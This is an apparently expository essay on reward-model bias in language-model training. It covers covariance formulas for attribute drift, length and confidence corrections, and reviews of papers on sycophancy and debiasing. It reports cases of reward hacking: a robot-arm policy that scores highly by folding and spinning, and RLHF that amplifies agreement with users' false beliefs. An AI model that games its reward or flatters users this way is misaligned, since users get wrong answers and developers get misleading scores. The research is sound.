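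LLM judges also vary. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests them for deference to authority, a possible bias, by adding book citations, web references and quotations from famous people. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding real references to answers did not raise the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score. Penalizing a real but useless reference is reasonable, but a judge that also penalized useful ones would be a poor standard for auditing citations.

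The four judges that Hou and colleagues studied could not open the citations they had to assess. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the response has the same problem. It may have learned that a famous paper exists, but it can't check an obscure one.

The earlier calculation for confidence applies here too. Suppose a sound source should add 0.5 to the reward and an invented one should subtract 1.5. If a reward model can't tell them apart and 95% of the citations in its training data are sound, the best single adjustment is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 1.5 = +0.4 for every citation, including invented ones. Rewarding invented sources is a fault by the standard of correctness, but lowering the reward for all citations would also penalise the sound ones. It would be better to let the reward model look the sources up.

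## Which estimate predicts what a language model trained on the reward will do?

A developer about to train a policy on a reward model wants to know whether the policy's answers will become longer, more confident or fuller of citations. An editing experiment may not predict this, because training doesn't edit responses. Best-of-n picks one whole response out of several, and reinforcement learning makes whole responses more or less likely. If a policy's long answers tend to be its good ones, rewarding good answers will also produce more long ones, even if the reward model slightly penalises length. Similarly, a company that hires for experience ends up with older staff, even if it prefers the younger of two equally experienced applicants.

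This is the best argument for using the observational association, and it can be made exact.

### Why the first change follows the association

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref. The ideal solution is

π_η(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(ηR(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here η is the strength of the optimisation, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. At η = 0 the policy is the same as the starting policy, and a larger η (a weaker penalty) moves it further towards high rewards. Some papers write β for η, and others use it for 1/η.

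To see how an attribute's frequency changes, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to η. The derivative of log Z(x) is the policy's current average reward for that prompt, so

d/dη log π_η(y | x) = R(x, y) − E_η[R]

A response gains probability if it scores above the current average and loses probability if it scores below. Let A be 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the rate above by A and averaging over the policy's responses gives

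d/dη E_η[A] = E_η[A × (R − E_η[R])] = Cov_η(A, R)

The share of responses with the attribute therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between attribute and reward, among the responses the policy currently writes. The effect of editing the attribute doesn't appear in the formula. If p is the current share, the covariance is

Cov_η(A, R) = p(1 − p) × (E_η[R | A = 1] − E_η[R | A = 0])

The difference in brackets is the observational association, measured on the policy's own responses to one prompt.

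Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this relation to explain how training on human preferences can make a language model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They also give an exact formula for a large change in η:

change in the share = Cov_ref(A, exp(ηR)) / Z(x)

This estimate uses only responses from the starting policy, so an auditor could in principle predict the whole course of training before it begins. But exp(ηR) grows so fast that at high η a few top-scoring responses dominate the estimate. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change as η rises.

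These formulas apply to each prompt separately, and the overall change is the average over prompts. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt has no effect, because it cancels with Z(x). In the earlier example with travel plans and factual questions, an extra point for every travel answer doubled the pooled association but would not change the trained policy.

The effect of training also depends on the mix of answers to each prompt. Half of all the answers in that example are long, but for any one prompt the share is either 90% or 10%, so p(1 − p) is 0.09 instead of 0.25. The share of long answers would at first rise by 0.072 per unit of η, compared with 0.2 if every prompt had an even mix. Comparisons within prompts also weight each prompt by p(1 − p), which is appropriate here because there are few differences for training to act on when a prompt's answers are nearly all alike. In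 the training runs of *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 57% of the groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong, and those groups gave the policy almost no usable signal.

### The running example under training

Suppose a policy starts with the same mix of answers as before, in which half are long, 80% of the long ones are good, and 30% of the short ones are good. The table shows what happens under R = 2Q − 0.2L, except for the last column, which uses R = 0.6 + 0.8L. This second reward model ignores quality but gives the long and short starting answers the same average rewards as the first.

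| η | Long answers | Good answers | Association of length with reward | Long answers under R = 0.6 + 0.8L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | +0.80 | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 89% | +0.21 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 95% | −0.02 | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | over 99.9% | −0.20 | 98% |
| 10 | 27% | over 99.9% | −0.20 | over 99.9% |

Under R = 2Q − 0.2L, the share of long answers rises at first, although length lowers the reward of every answer. This happens because long answers are more often good, and the 2 points for a good answer outweigh the 0.2 penalty for length. An auditor who knew only the effect of length would have wrongly predicted a fall.

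The share peaks at about 64% and then falls. By η = 1.5, most of the poor answers are gone, and 90% of the remaining short answers are good. Length no longer indicates much about quality, so almost nothing except the penalty still affects length. The association among the policy's own answers falls from +0.8 to −0.2, which is the interventional effect.

The interventional effect also has an exact meaning at every stage of training. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

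π_η(y′ | x) / π_η(y | x) = [π_ref(y′ | x) / π_ref(y | x)] × exp(η × (R(x, y′) − R(x, y)))

If y′ is a padded copy of y and padding lowers the reward by 0.2, then at η = 10 the ratio of the padded copy's probability to the original's is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 times its starting value. The effect predicts how training will shift probability between two versions of an answer, while the association predicts how common the attribute will become across all the policy's answers. In the example, these two changes go in opposite directions until η is about 1.5.

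Both reward models in the table have the same association at the start, so the share of long answers begins to rise at the same rate under each. By η = 10, one policy writes mostly short answers and the other writes almost only long ones. Shortening a few dozen answers and scoring them again would show in advance which outcome to expect.

In this example, the share of long answers starts to fall sooner with best-of-n. With R = 2Q − 0.2L, the share is 53% for the best of two, 48% for the best of four and 7% for the best of sixteen. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a short good answer always beats a long good one, however small the difference in reward.

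The turn happens here because quality has a ceiling. Once nearly every answer is good, training can't gain anything more from quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* also works through a case without a ceiling, where attributes are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Raising η then shifts the attributes' averages without changing their covariances, so each attribute keeps drifting in its original direction. Even an attribute with zero weight in the reward drifts indefinitely if it correlates with one that has a positive weight. Real quality probably lies between these cases, since a policy can exhaust the easy improvements on a factual question much sooner than on a long essay.

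### When the policy separates the attribute from quality

The case for the interventional effect is stronger when training leads to responses that were rare at the start. Suppose a policy initially pads a short answer with filler one-thousandth as often as it gives the plain version. Padded answers are so rare in the sample that they hardly affect the association between length and reward, which mostly reflects ordinary long answers.

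If padding raises the reward by 0.8, though, the padded version becomes about three times as likely as the plain one at η = 10. If padding lowers the reward by 0.2, the padded version's probability stays negligible. The auditor has to run an experiment that adds padding to find out which to expect.

Tien and colleagues give an extreme example of a policy whose behavior falls outside the data used to train its reward. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and the learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs of movements correctly. It correctly gave a lower score to a movement in which the arm only folded up than to one that reached the target. But the policy trained on this reward folded the arm and also spun it very fast. This policy reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward, yet the learned reward gave it an average score of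 45.0 and the other policy 3.4. The reward's scores on ordinary movements did not show how highly it would score spinning.

In practice, a policy also has to produce a response before training can reinforce it. The runs in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* each sampled 25,600 answers. A run that size would contain about 26 examples of something that occurs once in a thousand answers, but probably none of something that occurs once in a million. The formula for π_η leaves this out because it assumes training can find every response with a nonzero probability.

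### Whose responses to measure

The auditor has to measure the association on answers from the policy that the developer will train. In the earlier table of four datasets, the reward R = 2Q − 0.2L had associations with length ranging from +0.8 to −1.2. An auditor with the last dataset, where short answers were usually better, would predict that length falls rapidly, but the answers of the policy in the running example would get longer at first. The prediction would also be wrong later in training, because −1.2 greatly overstates the length penalty that remains once nearly all answers are good.

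*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a more general result for rewards modified to remove a bias. Even when the reward model, the modification and the audit data stay the same, training can improve or worsen the true reward, and leave other biases unchanged or increase them, depending on the starting policy. No score computed from the audit data can distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited response. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

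Wang and colleagues considered defining bias by the policy's own responses. An appendix to their paper gives this alternative to the counterfactual pairs they used:

R(A) = E_x[ E_{y∼π}[R(x, y) | A(y) = 1] − E_{y∼π}[R(x, y) | A(y) = 0] ]

For each prompt, this definition compares the average reward of the policy's responses with and without the attribute, then averages over prompts. They call it natural but didn't use it, because the averages over all possible responses are hard to estimate and responses with the attribute may be very rare. In their own data, five of the 17 attributes they tested, including triple spacing and the phrase "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of the sampled responses, and three more appeared in 2% or fewer.

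An attribute's rarity makes the definition hard to use, but it also limits how much the attribute can spread early in training. Suppose a policy uses triple spacing once in a million answers and gains 1 point of reward from it. By the formula, the policy would still use it in only about one in 7,000 answers at η = 5, and in half of them at about η = 14. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. They argue that these biases are still worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which will emerge.

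The definition also isn't quite the quantity that predicts drift, because it weights every prompt equally and leaves out p(1 − p). Suppose half the answers to one prompt are long and score 0.2 more than the short ones, while 1% of the answers to another prompt are long and score 1 point less. The average difference is −0.4, but the covariances between length and reward are +0.05 and about −0.01, so the policy's answers would at first become longer on average.

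### Length in early training runs

The best-known evidence on length comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in three settings: WebGPT (questions with human preference labels), Stack (technical questions with preferences taken from upvotes), and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

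To find out how much of the reward gain came with length, they sorted answers from before and after training by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band. The last column gives the gain within bands as a share of the total gain. The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

| Setting | Correlation of length with reward | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after training | Share of reward gain at similar length |
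|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |

The answers became longer in all three settings, as the positive correlations would predict. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came with a shift to longer answers. That estimate relies on few comparisons, because the trained model wrote few answers as short as the original ones. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, 15.1% of the gain occurred among answers of similar length.

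However, the other 98%, or 85%, is not necessarily an effect of length. In the running example, the average reward rises by 0.66 between η = 0 and η = 1. By the same calculation, about 10% of that gain comes from longer answers, even though length itself lowers the reward. Long answers are better on average, so a shift towards them also raises quality, and the calculation includes the reward for that quality in the gain from length.

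Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on altered reward models, such as ones trained on data balanced by length. In their tables, the sign of the correlation between reward and length matched the direction of drift. Answers became longer in all ten runs with a positive correlation, and shortened from 203 tokens to 148 in the only run with a negative one (−0.09, on Stack). The size of the correlation was a poorer guide. On RLCD, the policy trained on the reward model with the weakest correlation, 0.43, produced the longest answers. This is not so surprising, because a correlation removes the spread of the rewards and of the lengths, and the rate of drift depends on both.

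In another experiment, they replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, as judged by language models simulating human annotators. Policies trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63% of the time. The simulated annotators may have favoured length. Another possible explanation, suggested by the covariance identity, is that rewarding length alone also raises quality if longer answers tend to be better. In the running example, the reward R = 0.6 + 0.8L raises the share of good answers from 55% to 64% at η = 1.

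When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for diverging from the starting model, the length-only policies won only 53%, 58% and 51% of comparisons. This fits the idea that length and quality become less correlated under stronger optimisation, at least outside Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

### Do measured differences predict later behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested this for sycophancy in 2026, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user had the higher average reward.

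They then applied best-of-n to a different model's ordinary responses. As n grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. They used the same reward model to measure the difference and to select the responses, so some success was to be expected. But the result is still informative, because the responses used to measure the difference came from another model and followed explicit instructions, and the direction carried over to ordinary responses.

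This experiment can't show whether the association or the effect is the better predictor, because agreeing with a false belief makes an answer wrong, so the attribute and low quality largely coincide. Counting the questions on which agreement scored higher doesn't predict the overall change either. They were a minority, yet a version of the model trained with PPO was more sycophantic on the full set. This may be because the rewards for agreement were larger on those questions, or because the model was more evenly split there between agreeing and correcting.

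*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It found that best-of-n sampling made a keyword more common when the keyword occurred in a policy's better answers, even with reward models that disfavoured it in matched pairs. The keyword did not become more common when it was unrelated to answer quality.

Predicting the size of a change is harder than predicting its direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how temporary shifts in raters' judgements could pass through a reward model into a policy, but does not measure the size of this effect in real systems. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to favour a certain kind of response when the accompanying document contained a trigger. Adding the trigger while keeping the response fixed raised the reward by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another.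 The trained policy shifted by only about 0.08 and 0.12 respectively, or 17% to 23% as much.

Those percentages probably don't transfer to other training runs. If half of a policy's responses have an attribute that adds 0.5 to the reward, and they are otherwise like the rest, the share of responses with the attribute rises by 12 percentage points at η = 1 and by 42 points at η = 5. If only 1% of responses have it at the start, the increases are about 0.6 and 10 points.

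## What goes wrong when a correlational estimate is used to correct a reward model?

A common way to correct a length bias is to estimate how reward varies with length and subtract the estimate from every score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the bias at each length from the average reward of answers near that length. A refined version fits a smooth curve with locally weighted regression, which gives answers of similar length more influence. This raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small model to fit the curve, because earlier corrections assumed a straight line or did not describe the shape of the bias.

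A better curve describes the association more accurately, but the association may still differ from the effect. In the running example, answers are either long or short, so the best possible curve consists of the two average rewards, 1.4 for long answers and 0.6 for short ones. Subtracting the difference of 0.8 from every long answer turns R = 2Q − 0.2L into R = 2Q − L. Both groups now average 0.6, so repeating the audit would show no association, and the correction would appear to have worked. But the reward model, which already penalised length slightly, now penalises it five times as heavily. The reward for long good answers has dropped from 1.8 to 1.0, and their chance of beating a short good answer has dropped from 45% to 27%.

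An accuracy benchmark would not detect this either, because every good answer still scores higher than every poor one. The difference appears when a developer trains a policy. The last two columns give the trained policy's answers at η = 1, with the same starting mix as before.

| Correction | Reward | Association with length | Effect of length | Good answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
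| None | 2Q − 0.2L | +0.8 | −0.2 | 89% | 63% |
| Subtract the association | 2Q − L | 0 | −1.0 | 85% | 44% |
| Subtract the effect | 2Q | +1.0 | 0 | 90% | 68% |

An auditor who had edited the answers to vary their length would have measured an effect of −0.2 and added 0.2 to the rewards of the long answers. The corrected reward would depend only on quality, but its association with length would rise from +0.8 to +1.0. Someone who checked only the association would therefore wrongly conclude that the correction had made the bias worse.

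The amount subtracted also depends on the audit data. In the four datasets described earlier, this reward model's associations with length were +0.8, 0, −0.2 and −1.2. Subtracting each one would produce reward models with length effects of −1.0, −0.2, 0 and +1.0. Only the third subtraction removes the length effect, and it uses the dataset in which long and short answers were equally good.

### When people wanted the longer answer

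*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) found signs of overcorrection in reward models trained on WebGPT's human preferences. The paper compared ordinary training with two ways of removing the correlation between reward and length. One balances the training data so that, for any given difference in length, the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer. The other, called Odin, trains separate outputs for length and quality and then discards the length output.

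| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues define the "length-sensitive" pairs in the last column only as pairs in which people chose the longer answer. People may have chosen it because it was correct. Any reward model that picks the longer answer less often will tend to make more errors on these pairs and fewer on the others. The 3 to 4 point drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that the two corrections removed something useful.

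The adaptive method, which they developed, sets how much length counts based on the question, so length can count differently for a request for an explanation than for a request for a fact. It learns this from the same preferences, so it still relies on associations. It was also slightly less accurate than ordinary training when they repeated the experiment with two other language models.

They then trained policies with PPO. The policy's answers averaged 198 tokens before training, 261 after training on the ordinary reward model and 125 after training on the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answers in 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, and the ordinary policy's in 45%. The adaptive policy won 37% of its comparisons and lost 28%. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 100 questions. If the test was that small, the adaptive policy's lead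 could be due to chance.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports a starker example, using the reward model FsfairX and RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers. After the locally weighted regression correction, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the worse answer was more elaborate, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer was more elaborate. Neither change was visible in the overall accuracy, which stayed at 71.3%.

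### Why the audit passes automatically

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes corrections of this kind with a general formula. Regress the reward on a list of attributes φ₁, φ₂, … in the audit data, and let gᵢ be the coefficient of attribute i. The correction is then

Mᵢ(R) = R − gᵢφᵢ

If someone repeats the regression on the same data after the correction, the coefficient of attribute i is exactly zero and the others are unchanged. This is true whatever gᵢ measured, so the zero coefficient is not evidence that the correction was right.

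The paper calls this operation associational because gᵢ is a regression coefficient, not an interventional effect. It adds that preference data alone cannot identify the attribute's causal contribution to the true reward. Editing responses wouldn't identify it either, since an edit doesn't show how much a reward model should add for length.

A correction can also nearly remove a correlation in pooled data but leave one within prompts. The same paper retested the locally weighted regression on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer reward models all ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K's maths problems, all five models ended with positive correlations, which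 were stronger than before for the four newer models. After the correction, the solutions selected by one reward model were correct 3.6 percentage points less often.

### One audit, four outcomes

Removing a reward model's preference for one attribute can change the policy in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* compares the policy trained on the original reward model with the policy trained on the corrected one. It classifies corrections by how the true reward and other spurious attributes change between the two policies. An attribute is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it.

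| Change in true reward | Other spurious attributes unchanged | Another spurious attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

No score computed from the audit data can reliably distinguish these outcomes. The proof uses a simple case in which responses vary in length, confidence and quality, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is quality, but the reward model adds up all three. In the audit data the three are uncorrelated, so the regression correctly gives each a coefficient of 1, and the corrected reward is confidence plus quality.

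By the covariance rule given earlier, removing length from the reward changes each attribute's average after training by −η times its correlation with length. Those correlations belong to the starting policy, and the audit data contain no information about them. Here are four starting policies at η = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
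|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and audit data, so the audit scores are identical. The correction for length was also exactly the right size, so an interventional estimate would not have prevented the bad outcomes.

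"Substitution" is a slightly misleading name for the third row, because confidence falls there. The definition covers any change in another spurious attribute, up or down. The proof also works with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, which would make confidence rise.

The result also assumes that the audit responses come from somewhere other than the starting policy. The paper acknowledges that if they come from that policy and the developer knows η, reweighting them can predict the outcome. The earlier formula from Shapira and colleagues uses this reweighting, which has the same weakness with rare responses.

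### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tested a correction in real training, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. Training ran for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The correction subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting used four random seeds.

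| Measurement | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia questions) | 56% | 41% |

In the third row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

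The explanation is less certain. The paper describes the result as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. But hedging takes words, so a length penalty could also make answers sound more confident by discouraging hedges. A rise of 0.04 in stated confidence also doesn't explain a 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work towards a correct answer, which would matter less on multiple-choice questions.

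The researchers also chose the penalties in advance instead of estimating them from a regression. The experiment therefore shows how a length correction can affect a policy, but not that an interventional estimate would have led to a safer penalty.

Other attributes can be linked to length. The paper examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

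### Evidence that a correction worked

To classify a correction, a developer has to compare a policy optimised on the original reward model with one optimised on the corrected model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that measuring the true reward and the other spurious attributes under both policies is enough for this. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. The paper recommends running best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two different starting policies. It also recommends tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, and reporting whether the correction changed the overall spread of the rewards. The spread matters because doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling η.

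None of the 30 published correction methods and related studies surveyed in the paper reported all the evidence needed. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the paper's own retests. Twelve others reported better results from a policy but did not track a stated list of other attributes. The remaining 13 did not measure how a policy's true reward changed.

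This doesn't mean that all 30 corrections failed, and some of the twelve may well have succeeded. Even a developer who follows the recommendations can rule out substitution only among the attributes they measured.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

A developer can add training examples that show which changes should matter, instead of subtracting a fitted amount. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes, and the better version in each pair is labeled as preferred.

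Crome also trains on examples of differences that should not matter. It takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. For instance, two answers about vaccines might appear under a question about repairing a bicycle. Neither answer is useful there, so Crome labels the pair a tie, and training moves the predicted chance of either one winning towards 50%. The developer doesn't have to list the suspected biases in advance. The final training set includes the new pairs that were difficult for an ordinary reward model or that it got wrong.

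Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. It also improved best-of-n selection on several benchmarks, including GSM8K.

This avoids the mistake of subtracting an association, because the labels come from deliberate changes in quality. But a rewrite that improves accuracy may also add words, so the new pairs could link length with quality. The ties are meant to break that link, but they only show that length shouldn't matter when both answers are irrelevant. The reward model still has to generalize from them to relevant answers. The method also depends on the language model choosing the right quality attributes.

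The best-of-n tests go beyond audit data, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the chosen answers also became longer or more confident. Kim, Oh and Lee apply a similar approach to length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, training on pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity.

### Removing an internal direction

*One Bias After Another* edits the reward model's internal state instead of retraining it. Let h be that state just before the final layer, written as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged h over verbose correct maths solutions and over concise ones, made in the way described earlier. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every response:

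h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the direction completely. If the final layer computes the reward as w · h, the new reward is R − α(w · p)(p · h). The method therefore still subtracts from each score, but the amount depends on how strongly the reward model's internal state represents verbosity, not on the word count.

Correlations are a poor test of such a correction. On RewardBench2, correcting the older DeBERTa model lowered its correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Correcting Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised verbose maths solutions, raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31. Removing a penalty on verbosity should raise the correlation, but an auditor looking only at correlations would conclude that the second correction had failed.

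In best-of-n tests, removing the length direction improved AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, while accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. That drop is within the paper's 5-point threshold for a meaningful loss, but the threshold is generous, about equal to the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The AlpacaEval test used a direction built from AlpacaEval prompts, so it doesn't show that the maths direction works for general chat.

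Contrastive pairs are a better source for the direction than a regression on natural responses, but removing that direction may also remove other useful information. The results for stated confidence suggest this happens. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between correctness and preferred confidence from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. For sycophancy, no tested correction reduced agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

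*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with this paper, still classifies the method as associational. When retested there, the method improved results for four of the five reward models, but true reward fell in at least one setting. The best-of-n tests provide stronger evidence than an audit alone, but neither paper trained a policy on the corrected rewards or checked whether the selected answers became more confident.

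### Holding neurons at their typical values

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* edits individual neurons. Its method, CIRM, uses 500 RewardBench examples to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. Whenever the reward model scores a response, CIRM sets those neurons to their median values. The comparison between two responses becomes

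R(y₁, m*) − R(y₂, m*)

where m* is the set of median values. The paper describes this as a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of the response on the reward with those neurons held fixed.

CIRM intervenes on neurons but chooses them by correlation. In the running example, a neuron that responded only to quality would have a correlation of 0.50 with length, because long answers are more often good. CIRM could select it as a length neuron and remove information about quality. Editing answers and choosing the neurons that respond to the edit would be a better test.

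CIRM changed FsfairX very little. It held fewer than 0.1% of the neurons constant, and accuracy on RewardBench examples where the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. The fitted length correction raised that accuracy to 86.0%. CIRM avoids the fitted correction's large losses partly because it makes much smaller changes.

Of the three methods, only CIRM was also tested on trained policies. The researchers used the corrected reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers, then trained Llama and Gemma models directly on those pairs. With rewards from GRM, a smaller reward model, CIRM raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. The win rate rose in three of the four combinations of policy and reward model. Scores on MT-Bench, another test of chatbots, rose in two and fell in two. A simple length penalty gave better length-controlled win rates than CIRM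 in all four combinations, but lower ordinary win rates.

The researchers also measured all five attributes in Gemma's answers after training, which is close to the evidence that *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends. With GRM as the reward model, the length penalty made answers shorter than the original Gemma model's, while exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. The fitted length correction raised them to 0.62, while CIRM left them almost unchanged at 0.49 and shortened answers by only about 2%. With FsfairX, exclamation marks did not rise. The researchers didn't measure stated confidence or sycophancy, so CIRM could have changed those unnoticed.
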